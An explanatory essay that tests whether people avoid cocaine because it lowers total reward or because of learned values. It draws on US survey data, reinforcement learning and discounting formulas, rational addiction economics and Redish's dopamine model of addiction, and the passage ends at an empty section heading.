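# Why people avoid cocaine: the argument from total reward and its limits

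## The puzzle and the ideas it rests on

Cocaine is a stimulant extracted from coca leaves. It gives a short, intense high by acting on the brain's reward system, a group of connected structures through which humans and other animals learn what is worth doing. It acts on this system chemically, from inside the brain, rather than through the senses as food and drink do.

Psychologists and computer scientists usually explain how reward shapes behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, quotes a well-known textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. If that definition describes people, then someone who knows of a very large reward and can get it should do so. Yet most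 people have a fair idea of what cocaine is supposed to feel like, and most never take it.

One explanation for why people avoid cocaine is that its harms outlast its brief high, so using it brings less total reward over time than abstaining. A rival explanation is that people refuse cocaine because it would damage things they have come to care about, and that total reward plays no part in the decision. To compare these explanations, we need to know how common avoidance is and to distinguish several technical terms that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

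### How many people take cocaine

The most detailed recent figures come from the United States, where the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) surveys people aged 12 or older every year. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), 1.7% of them, or 4.9 million people, had used cocaine in the past year, with no significant trend since 2021. SAMHSA's detailed tables show that 14.1%, or 40.8 million, had ever used it, so about 86% never had. Including young people in the survey explains only a little of this, since the same tables imply that only about 17% of people aged 26 or older, who have had years to try cocaine, had ever used it.

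Worldwide, the share is smaller. UN News (2026), citing the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's World Drug Report, reported 25 million cocaine users in 2024. It also reported 331 million users of any drug, or 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, which means roughly one person in 200 in that age group used cocaine.

A shortage of cocaine does not seem to be the main reason people avoid it. Production has more than quadrupled in ten years, to an estimated 4,000 tonnes, according to *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The number of users grew much less, from 17 million to 25 million over the decade to 2023, according to the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper. Nor do Americans avoid illegal drugs in general. In SAMHSA's survey, 69.8 million people used an illicit drug in 2025. Most of them used marijuana, and only about 7% used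 cocaine.

These surveys surely miss some users. SAMHSA's survey leaves out prisoners, people in long-term hospitals and homeless people outside shelters, and some respondents will not admit to using an illegal drug. But the figure of 86% would have to be too high by more than 36 percentage points for the true share to be a minority.

An explanation of why people avoid cocaine has to cover people who have felt its effects as well as people who never have. Of the 40.8 million living Americans who have tried cocaine, 4.9 million used it in the past year, so about seven in eight went at least a year without it. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) counted 2.0 million users in the past month, about one in twenty of those who have ever tried the drug. Some of the others stopped after a period of dependence, and many may have lost touch with their suppliers.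 Still, not knowing what the high feels like cannot be what keeps them away.

### Reward, and reward added up over time

*Reward*, in the technical sense, is the signal that a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. If someone tells a joke at dinner and the whole table laughs, the laughter triggers a reward, and they tell more jokes of that sort in future. Reward can also be negative, as when the table goes quiet. In a computer program, reward is a number that the programmer's code passes to the learning algorithm, and in a brain it is whatever signal plays the same role.

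A *reward curve* plots reward against time. The area under the curve, with stretches below zero counted as negative, is the *total reward*, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return. In an example with invented numbers, a drinker receives a reward of +5 an hour for four hours, then −3 an hour during a ten-hour hangover (leaving out sleep). The total reward is 20 − 30 = −10, so the evening was bad overall, though a person who looked only at the peak of +5 would call it a success.

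That sum treats an hour tomorrow as equal to an hour now. Often people do not, and learning algorithms usually do not either. They use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which they multiply a reward once for each step that it lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where G is the total and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Anyone who prefers £10 today to £11 next month is discounting. For the drinker it makes a great deal of difference. With γ = 0.99 per hour the evening still comes out at about −7.9. With γ = 0.9 it comes out at about +4.4, because most of the hangover now lies too far ahead to weigh much. Nothing about the evening has changed. So the claim that a drug "loses on total reward" is incomplete until somebody says how heavily they discount, and a person who discounts steeply need not have made any mistake in the arithmetic.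 They are adding up a different quantity.

### Predicting reward and learning from it

A learner cannot add up rewards that have not arrived yet, so it has to estimate them. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total reward to expect from a situation, an action or a plan. Standing in a queue outside a cinema brings almost no reward in itself, but it has a high value because it leads to the film. In some idealised algorithms, these estimates spread backwards from a large reward to every situation that leads to it, however remote. This is how Turner arrives at the example of a learner who must cross the world for cocaine. Real learners' estimates are rougher and can be too high or too low.

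They improve through *prediction error*, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that the learner predicted. Schultz (2011), in *Potential Vulnerabilities of Neuronal Reward, Risk, and Decision Mechanisms to Addictive Drugs*, a review by a Cambridge neuroscientist, writes it in its simplest form as

δ(t) = R(t) − V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + kδ(t)

where R is the reward received on trial t, V the prediction, δ the error, and k the learning rate, which sets how far one surprise moves the prediction. Suppose a customer tries the cake in a new café, expecting a reward of 4, and gets 8. The error is +4. With k = 0.5 the prediction for the next visit rises to 6. The same cake then gives an error of +2, and the prediction rises to 7. By the tenth visit the error has all but vanished, although the cake is as good as it ever was. A change in what the learner expects can also produce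 an error, before any reward arrives. Once the customer knows the cake, the pleasant surprise comes on turning the corner and finding the café open.

*Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. In Turner's example, someone eats pizza with friends after work, and the taste sets off a reward. In the minutes before, the person had thought that seeing friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, had taken out a wallet and had lifted a slice. Credit assignment makes many of these thoughts and actions more likely in similar situations. None of the strengthened thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking that pizza would be very rewarding, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. Much of the later disagreement is about how often people think that way.

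The last distinction is between two ways a learner can make choices, and most people use both. *Model-free* choice relies on stored values, built up from past rewards, without looking ahead to what the action will bring this time. *Model-based* choice predicts the outcomes of the possible actions and compares them. A commuter who drives towards the usual bridge out of habit is making a model-free choice. If she remembers that the bridge is closed today and works out another route, her choice is model-based.

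This matters for cocaine because the 86% of Americans who have never taken the drug have no stored value for it from their own experience. When they turn it down, they must be relying either on a prediction about what would follow, based on what they have heard and seen, or on a value learned elsewhere that carries over, such as a dislike of losing control. People who have used cocaine and stopped do have a stored value for it, which was presumably high at some point.

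### What cocaine does to dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Neurons in the midbrain release it into the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning and starting actions. A transporter protein then carries it back into the cells that released it. This process, called reuptake, normally ends the signal. Cocaine blocks the transporter, so dopamine builds up in the gaps between cells.

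According to Schultz, cocaine immediately makes brief pulses of dopamine larger and raises the background level of dopamine, even though the dopamine neurons fire less. Jones and colleagues observed the larger pulses in 1995, when they stimulated slices of striatum with a single electrical pulse and found that dopamine rose further at higher doses of cocaine. More slowly, cocaine also strengthens the excitatory connections onto dopamine neurons, which makes them fire in stronger bursts later on.

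In Schultz's account, most dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors. They fire a pulse when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and fall below their normal firing rate when it is worse than predicted. Cocaine enlarges the response to better-than-predicted rewards and, by raising the background level of dopamine, blunts the dip after disappointing ones. It also bypasses the sensory receptors that limit how strongly a meal can drive the dopamine system. Schultz therefore hypothesizes that the drug's predicted value could keep rising until it exceeded the reward the drug actually gives. He acknowledges considerable debate over whether dopamine causes learning at all.

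Schultz also remarks that drugs should count as aversive because of their long-term consequences, but that they rarely lead to avoidance because the rewarding effect overwhelms the aversive one. That may well be true of a brain already in contact with the drug. But the survey figures show that vast numbers of people avoid cocaine, so whatever causes this avoidance must be able to work before the drug reaches the brain or despite the memory of it.

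### Why reward, pleasure and dopamine must be kept apart

Dopamine, reward and pleasure are different things, though newspapers often use the words interchangeably. A customer eating a tenth slice of cake still receives a reward and may still enjoy it, but the cake produces hardly any dopamine response because it is no surprise. Adding up a person's dopamine responses over a lifetime would therefore give something closer to total surprise than to total reward. A surge of dopamine after cocaine is even weaker evidence of reward, because the drug produces part of the surge directly, whether or not anything better than expected has happened. We can't work out from the surge how much reward the drug gives, let alone how much a habit would give over ten years.

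Pleasure is a feeling, whereas reward is a signal with a particular effect on later behaviour. They often occur together, and Schultz lists positive feelings among the effects of rewards, alongside learning and approach. But one can occur without much of the other. Many people pick up their phones a hundred times a day and would not say they enjoy it much. Addiction researchers draw a related distinction between wanting a drug and liking it.

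The argument from total reward depends on reward in the technical sense, the teaching signal summed over time. The argument is easiest to illustrate with pleasure, as when a wonderful hour is followed by a wretched week. Reports of feelings are less secure as evidence, because they bear on the argument only to the extent that feelings follow the teaching signal, and researchers have no instrument that measures total reward in a human brain.

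Those who explain refusal by learned values also use "reward" to mean the signal. Turner thinks the word is misleading because of its pleasant associations, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. He says he does not know how pleasure relates to prediction error in the brain, but he does not think they are the same. The two sides therefore roughly agree on what reward is, but disagree about whether people aim at it.

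### The two questions

Turner calls an agent that aims at reward a *reward optimiser*. Besides getting a lot of reward, it reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. For example, it would take the reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. Such an agent should be drawn to *wireheading*, which means producing the reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it. Cocaine is about as close to wireheading as most people could get. *Learned values* are things in the world that an agent has come to want because they were present when it was rewarded, such as friends, a dog or being good at a job. An agent with such values may pass up a reward if taking it would mean losing those things.

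A person can do what maximises total reward without choosing on that basis. Someone who stays off cocaine for the sake of their children may end up with the most total reward available to them without ever considering it. Evidence that cocaine lowers total reward therefore does not show why people refuse it. People could also choose by total reward but estimate it wrongly, in which case some would take the drug when they should not, and others might avoid it for a poor reason.

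That leaves two questions that need separate answers. Does taking cocaine yield less total reward than avoiding it, and at what discount rates? And do people who turn it down do so by comparing total reward?

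## The case that avoiding cocaine maximises total reward

People who defend the total-reward account think that avoiding cocaine is consistent with maximising reward, because a reward maximiser compares total reward over time rather than peak intensity. A cocaine high adds to that total only while it lasts, and it ends the same evening. On their view, anyone who finds the avoidance puzzling is confusing the peak with the total.

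The rest of the curve is much longer. A crash follows the high, with low mood and tiredness. If one use leads to a habit, the harm can last for years as the user loses health, money, work and friends. A habit may also lower the reward from everything else. Medical Xpress' *Altered Perception of Reward in Human Cocaine Addiction* (2006) describes brain scans from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brain regions involved in experiencing reward responded more strongly to offers of larger sums of money in the comparison group, but not in people addicted to cocaine. If ordinary rewards shrink like this, a habit lowers the curve even on days when the user takes nothing. The study compares two groups, though, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone took the drug.

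Long-term reward is also a natural standard for judging a drug from the user's point of view. In *Drugs' rapid payoffs distort evaluation of their instrumental uses*, Ainslie (2011) recommends it over reproductive fitness, which is roughly how many surviving offspring a behaviour helps someone have.

In one version of the account, humans optimise for reward, but badly. When a decision matters, they picture a few outcomes, guess how rewarding or unpleasant each would be and take a rough average. Someone offered cocaine at a party might picture the rush, then a cousin who lost his flat, and say no without working out how likely either outcome is. On this view, the people who reason and predict best should come closest to maximising total reward. This prediction is open to doubt. Some very clever people knowingly give up reward when it conflicts with something they care deeply about, so the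 tendency may well be weak, if it exists.

### Adding up a single use

In compact form, the discounted sum is

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where Σ means adding up over all the steps t. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each step is a day. One use of cocaine adds 40 units of reward on day 0, compared with an ordinary day, and costs 3 units a day for the next 20 days. The high is more than 13 times as large as any single day's loss. Without discounting, G = 40 − (20 × 3) = −20, so a reward maximiser should say no.

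With discounting, the total becomes

G = 40 − 3(γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰)

and the answer depends on γ:

| Discount factor per day (γ) | Days until a cost counts half | Discounted cost | Total (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 60 | −20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 54.1 | −14.1 |
| 0.96 | 17 | 40.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 36.6 | +3.4 |

The choice changes at a γ just below 0.96 a day, which is extreme impatience. At 0.96, a harm a year away gets less than a millionth of the weight of the same harm today. A saver who wants 5% interest a year for putting off spending has a daily γ of about 0.9999, and for that person the example gives −19.9. So with these numbers, ordinary impatience can't explain why anyone uses cocaine.

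The size of the loss also matters. If the user loses only 1.5 units a day from the same use, the losses add up to 30, and the user gains 10 units overall even without discounting. Someone who has no job to lose, and whose friends all use the drug, may be in roughly that position.

The argument therefore covers only people who are patient enough and have enough to lose. It predicts that some people will use cocaine, and that they will tend to be impatient or have little at stake. There is some evidence that users are impatient. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Is more time in recovery associated with greater willingness to accept later rewards and more immediate costs?*, people with a substance use disorder discount delayed rewards and delayed costs more steeply than the general population does. But heavy drug use might itself make people impatient, so this pattern does not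 show that the impatience came first.

### Distance and risk

The sum also applies to the example of the learner who crosses the world for cocaine. Turner supposes that the drugs would be extremely rewarding, and that an algorithm called value iteration passes their value back to earlier and earlier steps of the trip, as far as the learner's front door. He thinks the conditions for this obviously don't hold in the real world.

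A defender of total reward can accept the algorithm and dispute the supposition. Value iteration passes back the total discounted reward, including everything that comes after the high. In the example above, with a γ of 0.99, taking the drug is worth −14.1. The learner would get more total reward by leaving the drug alone, even if it were on the kitchen table, and further rounds of value iteration would not change that.

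Another reply to Turner is that his conditions hold to a small extent, since some people travel abroad for easier access to drugs. Most don't, and on this reply the main reason is risk. People are unsure what cocaine would do to their health, whether they would become addicted and whether the police would catch them. Those who become addicted may have misjudged the long-term consequences, or may discount the future too heavily. Others take light or moderate amounts for years, and for them the total reward may be positive.

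The average loss is hard to see when only some users are harmed. Suppose that every user gains 40 units of reward, and that nine in ten lose nothing afterwards while the tenth develops a habit that takes away 600. The average loss is 60, so the average total is still −20. Yet nine users in ten can truthfully report that cocaine did them no harm, and someone who listens to their friends' stories could easily conclude that the drug is worth taking.

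Risk aversion is hard to fit into this account, though, because an agent that maximises expected total reward is not risk-averse about reward. It accepts any gamble with a positive average, however bad the worst outcome. If dislike of risk keeps people off cocaine when the average is positive, then either they are maximising something other than total reward, or their worry is itself a negative reward that counts towards the total. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the account harder to test, because nobody can observe the worry separately.

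Delicious food is a rough comparison. It is legal, cheap and socially accepted, and almost everybody eats it for pleasure, which fits the idea that people take intense rewards when the risk is low. This support is weak because few people organise their lives around delicious food either.

### The theory of rational addiction

Each use of cocaine changes the value of the next, which the example ignores. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy include this effect in a model that adds up utility over a lifetime. They call behaviour rational when a person follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time, and they claim that even strong addictions are usually rational in this sense.

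Utility is an economist's measure of how well an outcome suits a person's preferences. It replaces reward in the sum, but it is not a teaching signal, and it can include anything the person cares about. Evidence for the theory therefore supports the idea that people consider all the future consequences of taking a drug, but it is much weaker evidence that they judge those consequences by reward.

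Economists also use the word "addiction" broadly. Grossman and Chaloupka (1998), in *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior*, define it as any case in which consuming more of something in the past makes a person consume more of it now. Becker and Murphy therefore count religion, jogging and television as addictions.

In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on ordinary goods, on present use of the drug, c, and on a stock left by past use, S. Using the drug adds to the stock, and the stock gradually fades:

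rate of change of S = c − mS

where m is the rate at which the effects of past use disappear. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off, by lowering both utility and earnings. It also increases the benefit of using the drug now. The two effects sound contradictory, but an example with invented numbers shows how they fit together. Before someone has a habit, an evening without cocaine is worth 10 to them and an evening with it is worth 14. After a year of heavy use, the evening without it is worth 2 and the evening with it is worth 9. Both kinds of evening have become worse, yet the gain from taking the drug has risen from 4 to 7. Past use makes present use more appealing by ruining the alternative.

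A forward-looking person sees this coming. Becker and Murphy say that such a person pays a *full price* for the drug, which is the market price plus the money value of the harm that present use does to future utility and earnings. As the stock grows, the drug becomes more appealing, but the full price rises too. Present use leads to more future use only if the appeal rises faster. Near a steady level of use, that happens when

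(σ + 2m) × a > b

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future (so γ = e^−σ), a is how strongly the stock raises the appeal of present use, and b is how quickly the damage worsens as the stock grows. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.2. For a patient person with σ = 0.05, the left side is 0.45, so the drug isn't addictive. For an impatient person with σ = 0.3, the left side is 0.7, so the same drug is addictive. Becker and Murphy conclude that addiction involves an interaction between a person and a good, and that people who care mostly about the present are more prone to harmful addictions.

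When past use raises present use strongly enough, the model has a tipping point. A person whose stock of past use is below it does best to let use fall to zero, while a person above it does best to use more, often until use settles at a high level. Someone who has never taken cocaine normally starts well below the tipping point, so they stay at zero and need no willpower to do so. This is how the theory explains why 86% of Americans have never used the drug.

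Becker and Murphy also have to explain why anyone starts if avoiding cocaine maximises total reward. In their model, stressful events such as divorce, unemployment or war raise the demand for a drug or add directly to the stock. A temporary event can push somebody past the tipping point, and they may stay addicted after it ends. They mention American soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped when they came home, but many did not.

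Critics object that this theory implies addicts must be happy, since they are following their own best plan. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. A harder objection is that many addicts say they want to stop and look for ways to restrain themselves, which is odd behaviour for someone following a single consistent plan. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit outweigh the short-term loss. This reply seems inadequate. Someone who asks a friend to hide their money on Friday night does so because they expect to want something then that they don't want now, not because they are looking for an easier way to quit.

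### What the theory predicts about prices

If people weigh future harm when deciding whether to use a drug, news about that harm should change how much they use. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, published in 1964. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, even though the health damage was decades away for them. Becker and Murphy take this as persuasive evidence that smokers look ahead. They admit, however, that parental disapproval, which is immediate, may have a large effect on teenagers.

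The theory also makes predictions about money prices:

- A permanent price rise should reduce use more in the long run than in the short run, because the stock of past use takes time to run down.
- A temporary rise should have less effect than a permanent one.
- An expected rise next year should reduce use this year.

The last prediction is the most useful for testing the theory. Suppose a cocaine user learns that the drug will be much more expensive next year. If they look ahead, they have a reason to cut down now, because a habit built up this year will be expensive to maintain. A *myopic* user, one who ignores the future effects of present use, will carry on as before until the price changes.

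### A test on cocaine

Grossman and Chaloupka (1998), in *The demand for cocaine by young adults*, looked for this forward-looking behaviour in Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey that questions American high-school students in their final year and sends some of them further questionnaires every two years. They used the classes of 1976 to 1985, with follow-ups until 1989, which gave 38,885 yearly observations on roughly 13,000 people. They estimated the price of a pure gram in 139 cities, year by year, from over 25,000 drug purchases that police and federal agents had made to catch dealers. The average price was about $287 in 1982–84 dollars.

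They estimated an equation of this form:

Cₜ = θCₜ₋₁ + γθCₜ₊₁ + φPₜ + other factors

where C is cocaine use, P is the price, θ measures the pull of past use and φ should be negative. Because the questionnaires came two years apart, "past" and "future" use meant use two years before and two years after. If people are myopic, future use should have no effect of its own. If they look ahead, it should have a positive effect, and dividing its coefficient by the coefficient on past use gives the discount factor.

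A person with a lasting taste for cocaine will keep using it without planning anything, so a link between past, present and future use doesn't by itself show that people plan ahead. Grossman and Chaloupka tried to avoid this problem by relying on the part of past and future use that they could predict from other factors, mainly past and future prices and, in some versions, changes in marriage, work and income.

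Future use had a positive and statistically significant effect on current use in all eight versions of the main analysis. Use also responded strongly to price, with an overall estimated long-run price elasticity (the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price) of −1.35. On that estimate, a permanent 10% price cut would eventually raise total consumption by almost 14%, mostly by creating new users. A 10% rise lasting a year would reduce consumption by about 5%.

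The data also bear on the idea that people avoid cocaine when they have much to lose. In the preferred model, married people were about five percentage points less likely to use the drug than comparable single people, in a sample where 16% had used it in the past year. But among users, those who earned more took it more often, with about 0.9 more occasions a year for every extra $10,000. These users had more to lose, but they also had more money to spend on cocaine. The marriage result fits the rival account equally well, since people who love their families may refuse cocaine for their families' sake.

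The evidence for the tipping point is weaker. Becker and Murphy predict that few people will use cocaine steadily in small amounts. But users in this sample took it on only about nine occasions a year on average, and 69% of them used it again in the year covered by the survey two years later. These figures could combine people who were quitting with people who were escalating, but light use that lasts for years seems fairly common.

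### How far the test can be trusted

The estimated discount factors are the most awkward result for the total-reward argument. In the equations for whether people used cocaine at all, they ranged from 1.08 to 3.21. A factor above 1 would mean that people care more about the future than the present, which is hard to believe of anyone, especially young cocaine users. The equations for how often people used it gave more plausible values of 0.96 to 1.03, except for one that gave no meaningful value. When Grossman and Chaloupka fixed the factor at 0.95, their price estimates barely changed, and they conclude that data of this kind may be too limited to measure it precisely. This is a fair defence of their price estimates, but whether a drug loses on total reward depends on the discount factor.

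The effects of past, present and future prices are also hard to separate, because cities where cocaine was expensive in one year tended to be expensive in others (the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.93). In another check, Grossman and Chaloupka compared each person with their own average over the years, which removes lasting differences in temperament. The long-run elasticity then shrank from −2.04 to −0.67, and the figure of −1.35 is the average of the two. The effect of future use remained only in the version that used marriage, work and income, which cocaine may itself affect. Grossman and Chaloupka distrust this check because it magnifies errors in the price data. The sample also left out high school dropouts, who use more drugs.

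Other evidence is mixed. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, earlier results in favour of the theory are "very fragile". The paper offers a cleaner test, using cigarette tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Consumption fell before prices went up, so at least some smokers look ahead. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers were much more myopic than older and better educated smokers. That fits the claim that the argument applies only to people who are patient enough, though this evidence is also about tobacco. As for legal penalties, Chaloupka, Grossman and Tauras (1998), in *The Demand for Cocaine and Marijuana by Youth*, found that heavier penalties for possession reduced cocaine use among young people, but that fines would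 have to rise enormously to make much difference.

An opinion post on a former blog network, Scientific American's *Case study*, rejects the whole approach, complaining that economists treat a craving as a thoughtful decision. But Becker and Murphy's theory concerns the pattern of people's choices, and it can be right about the pattern even if nobody consciously adds anything up. However, much of the pattern does not require a long-term sum. Laboratory animals also take less of a drug when they have to press a lever more times for each dose, and nobody thinks they are comparing lifetime totals. A fall in use after a price rise is therefore poor evidence that people make such comparisons. A fall before the price rise is better evidence, but it shows only that they look some way ahead.

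## How imperfect prediction overvalues a short high

A person who aims at total reward can still take cocaine, because they choose by the total they predict, and that prediction can be wrong. A moderate error is enough. In the earlier example of a single use, a high worth 40 and 20 days at −3 each came to −20 without discounting. Someone who gives the loss of 60 only half its weight gets 40 − 30 = +10 and decides to take the drug. The predicted total becomes positive as soon as the loss gets less than two-thirds of its true weight.

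Some of these errors can occur in people who have never used cocaine. Others result from the drug's effects on the brain, so they can help explain why users continue but not why anyone starts. Much of the research concerns errors that the drug causes, but the survey figures are mostly about people who never started.

### Preferences that reverse as the drug gets closer

People and other animals don't seem to apply a constant discount factor (exponential discounting). According to Ainslie, every vertebrate that researchers have studied discounts along a hyperbola, which is steep at first and then flattens:

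V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward or cost, D is the delay before it arrives, and k is how steeply the person discounts (not the learning rate, which had the same letter earlier). With k = 0.1 a day, a reward loses half its value over the first 10 days of delay, but takes another 20 days to lose half of what is left.

Suppose that someone with this k is going to a party where cocaine will be on offer. The formula gives these values for the example:

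| Days before the party | Value of the high | Value of the 20-day cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.4 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 22.2 | 22.0 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | +8.0 |

A month before the party, the high and its harms are all far off, and the harms outweigh the high because there are so many of them. As the party approaches, the value of the high rises sharply, while most of the harms are still days or weeks away. About eight days before the party, the person's preference switches from avoiding cocaine to taking it, although they have learned nothing new about the drug. This reversal can't happen with exponential discounting, because each extra day of delay shrinks the high and the harms by the same proportion, so the total keeps the same sign.

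An addict who asks a friend to hide their money on Friday night seems to expect such a reversal, so hyperbolic discounting explains this behaviour better than Becker and Murphy's theory does.

Hyperbolic discounting is less clearly an error of prediction. The person at the party may know exactly what the next 20 days will be like and give them less weight. But they are likely to mispredict their own later choices. For example, someone may accept the invitation a month ahead, sure that they will refuse the drug, and then take it. Ainslie thinks people predict such choices poorly, partly because they avoid dwelling on a temptation in case doing so arouses their appetite. He concludes that total abstinence is sometimes a person's best long-run choice, because their valuation of the drug will shift again once it is near.

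Appetite can reverse a preference even without hyperbolic discounting. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, points out that arousal or a drug can make a reward temporarily more powerful, and that people seem not to anticipate the full increase ahead of time. Suppose the sight of cocaine raises the reward of the high from 40 units to 65. The undiscounted total is then +5, and the refusal a month earlier was the mistake. Better prediction therefore does not always favour abstinence.

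In the textbook chapter *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), University of Minnesota neuroscientist Redish writes that the steep discount rates of people with addictions also predict relapse, and that successful treatment may slow discounting in patients who started with very steep rates. In the example, lowering k from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the net value at the moment of choice −0.8, so the person refuses the drug even when it is in front of them.

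An experiment on rats supports the earlier suspicion that drug use can itself cause impatience. In *Previous Cocaine Exposure Makes Rats Hypersensitive to Both Delay and Reward Magnitude* (2007), Roesch, Takahashi and colleagues gave rats cocaine every day for two weeks. About six weeks later, the rats were unusually sensitive to both the delay and the size of a reward.

### Judging the future from a few vivid outcomes

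Seth Herd, a computational neuroscience researcher, suggested the rough method mentioned earlier, in which people average a few salient outcomes, such as the rush and a cousin who lost his flat. This method can leave out most of the harm. A cocaine high is one intense event and easy to picture, but no single scene represents 20 days of feeling slightly worse than usual. If someone pictures the rush (+40) and one flat day afterwards (−3), the average is +18.5, because it ignores how long each lasts. Counting all the harm at half its weight would be a smaller error.

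Small samples cause a different error. In the earlier case, every user gains 40 units and one in ten develops a habit that takes away 600, so the average is −20. Someone who judges by three users picked at random has a 73% chance of picking nobody with a habit and estimating +40. Otherwise the sample includes at least one user with a habit and the estimate is −160 or lower, so this method never gives a result close to −20.

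Some outcomes come to mind more easily than others, though. The cousin who lost his flat is much more memorable than a colleague who took cocaine twice at university and forgot about it. Salience can make cocaine look worse than it is, and some people may refuse it for that reason. A teenager whose friends use cocaine at weekends and a teenager whose brother died of it will average over very different outcomes. So we can't use Herd's suggestion to predict which way the errors will go unless we also know what each person finds salient.

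There is some indirect evidence that people discount distant outcomes partly because they can't picture them. Redish describes experiments in which people discounted the future less after receiving concrete cues about later rewards or imagining specific future events. In two studies published in 2018, they also used fewer drugs. Redish leaves open whether the reduced discounting caused the fall in drug use. Ainslie writes that the question of how people form expectations of distant events is unexplored, so the details of Herd's method are still a guess.

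People can also plan carefully from a false belief. Redish gives the example of a teenager who takes up smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him look cool and attract girls. He can hold this false belief about the world without ever having used the drug.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Experience ought to correct these mistakes, since a disappointing reward lowers the estimate. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that cocaine interferes with this correction. He wrote the prediction error on taking a drug as

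δ = max{γᵈ[R(S₂) + V(S₂)] − V(S₁) + D(S₂), D(S₂)}

V(S₁) ← V(S₁) + ηδ

Here S₁ is the situation before taking the drug and S₂ the situation afterwards. R is the reward, V the learned value, d the delay between the two situations and η the learning rate. D now means the surge of dopamine that the drug causes chemically. Without D, this is the ordinary learning rule, and the error δ shrinks to zero once V matches the reward, but when D is included, δ is always at least as large as the surge, so every use raises V again.

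In a simple example without discounting or any later reward, a drug gives a reward of 8 and has a D of 1, and the person taking it at first expects 4 and has a learning rate of 0.5. The predicted value is 6.5 after the first use, 7.75 after the second and about 8.4 after the third, which is already more than the drug gives. It then rises by 0.5 with every use and reaches 16.9 by the twentieth. For a cake with the same reward, the predicted value would settle at 8.

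The surge can be much smaller than this. In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. The simulated agents chose the drug less often when the alternative reward was larger, but the more they had taken the drug, the larger the alternative had to be to draw them away from it. Raising the cost reduced their drug-taking only about half as steeply as their pursuit of natural rewards.

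Redish disagrees with Becker and Murphy, who model the addict as following the best available plan. In his model, addicts eventually choose a smaller reward over a larger one because they overestimate the smaller one. He predicts that users will respond less and less to price as they gain experience. Grossman and Chaloupka's elasticity of −1.35 can't show whether he is right, since it mostly reflects people who start using cocaine when it gets cheaper.

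Redish thinks the brain's own adaptations would keep value from growing without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before. In any case, D doesn't influence a first use. In the simulations, the agents take the drug early on because it is rewarding in the ordinary way, and the surge only gradually becomes the main reason they use it.

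### Tests of Redish's model

If a bell always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it hears the bell. If a light then comes on with the bell, the rat learns little about the light, because the bell already predicts the food and there is no prediction error. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Redish's model predicts that blocking should not occur when a drug replaces the food, because in the model a drug always produces a prediction error, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

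The first results went against the model. According to Redish's later chapter, Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that animals show blocking with drugs too. In 2010 Marks and colleagues let rats press either of two levers for the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the rats should have come to value the remaining lever more, but their behaviour did not fit this prediction.

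In a 2014 experiment, Jaffe and colleagues tested whether only some animals overvalue a drug. All the rats showed blocking for food, and most showed it for nicotine. As the model predicts, the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking for it.

This defence of the model is plausible, because most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Redish notes that a similarly small proportion of laboratory animals keep taking a drug despite excessive effort or harm. But the supporting result comes from nicotine, which raises dopamine less directly than cocaine does. The defence also narrows the theory to drugs' effects on certain individuals, and the model doesn't explain what makes them different.

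There is better evidence for another prediction, that experienced animals should have one surge of dopamine at the cue that signals the drug and another at the drug itself. Researchers have observed both surges, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, tests of the idea in humans have given less clear results.

The same review notes that if addiction depended on a chemical surge, only drugs would be addictive, yet some people gamble in much the same compulsive way. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers one possible explanation. In its simulations, a learner formed a picture of which situations lead to its goal and did not update it as its behaviour changed. Large positive prediction errors then persisted, even with no drug acting on dopamine.

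### A need that grows with use

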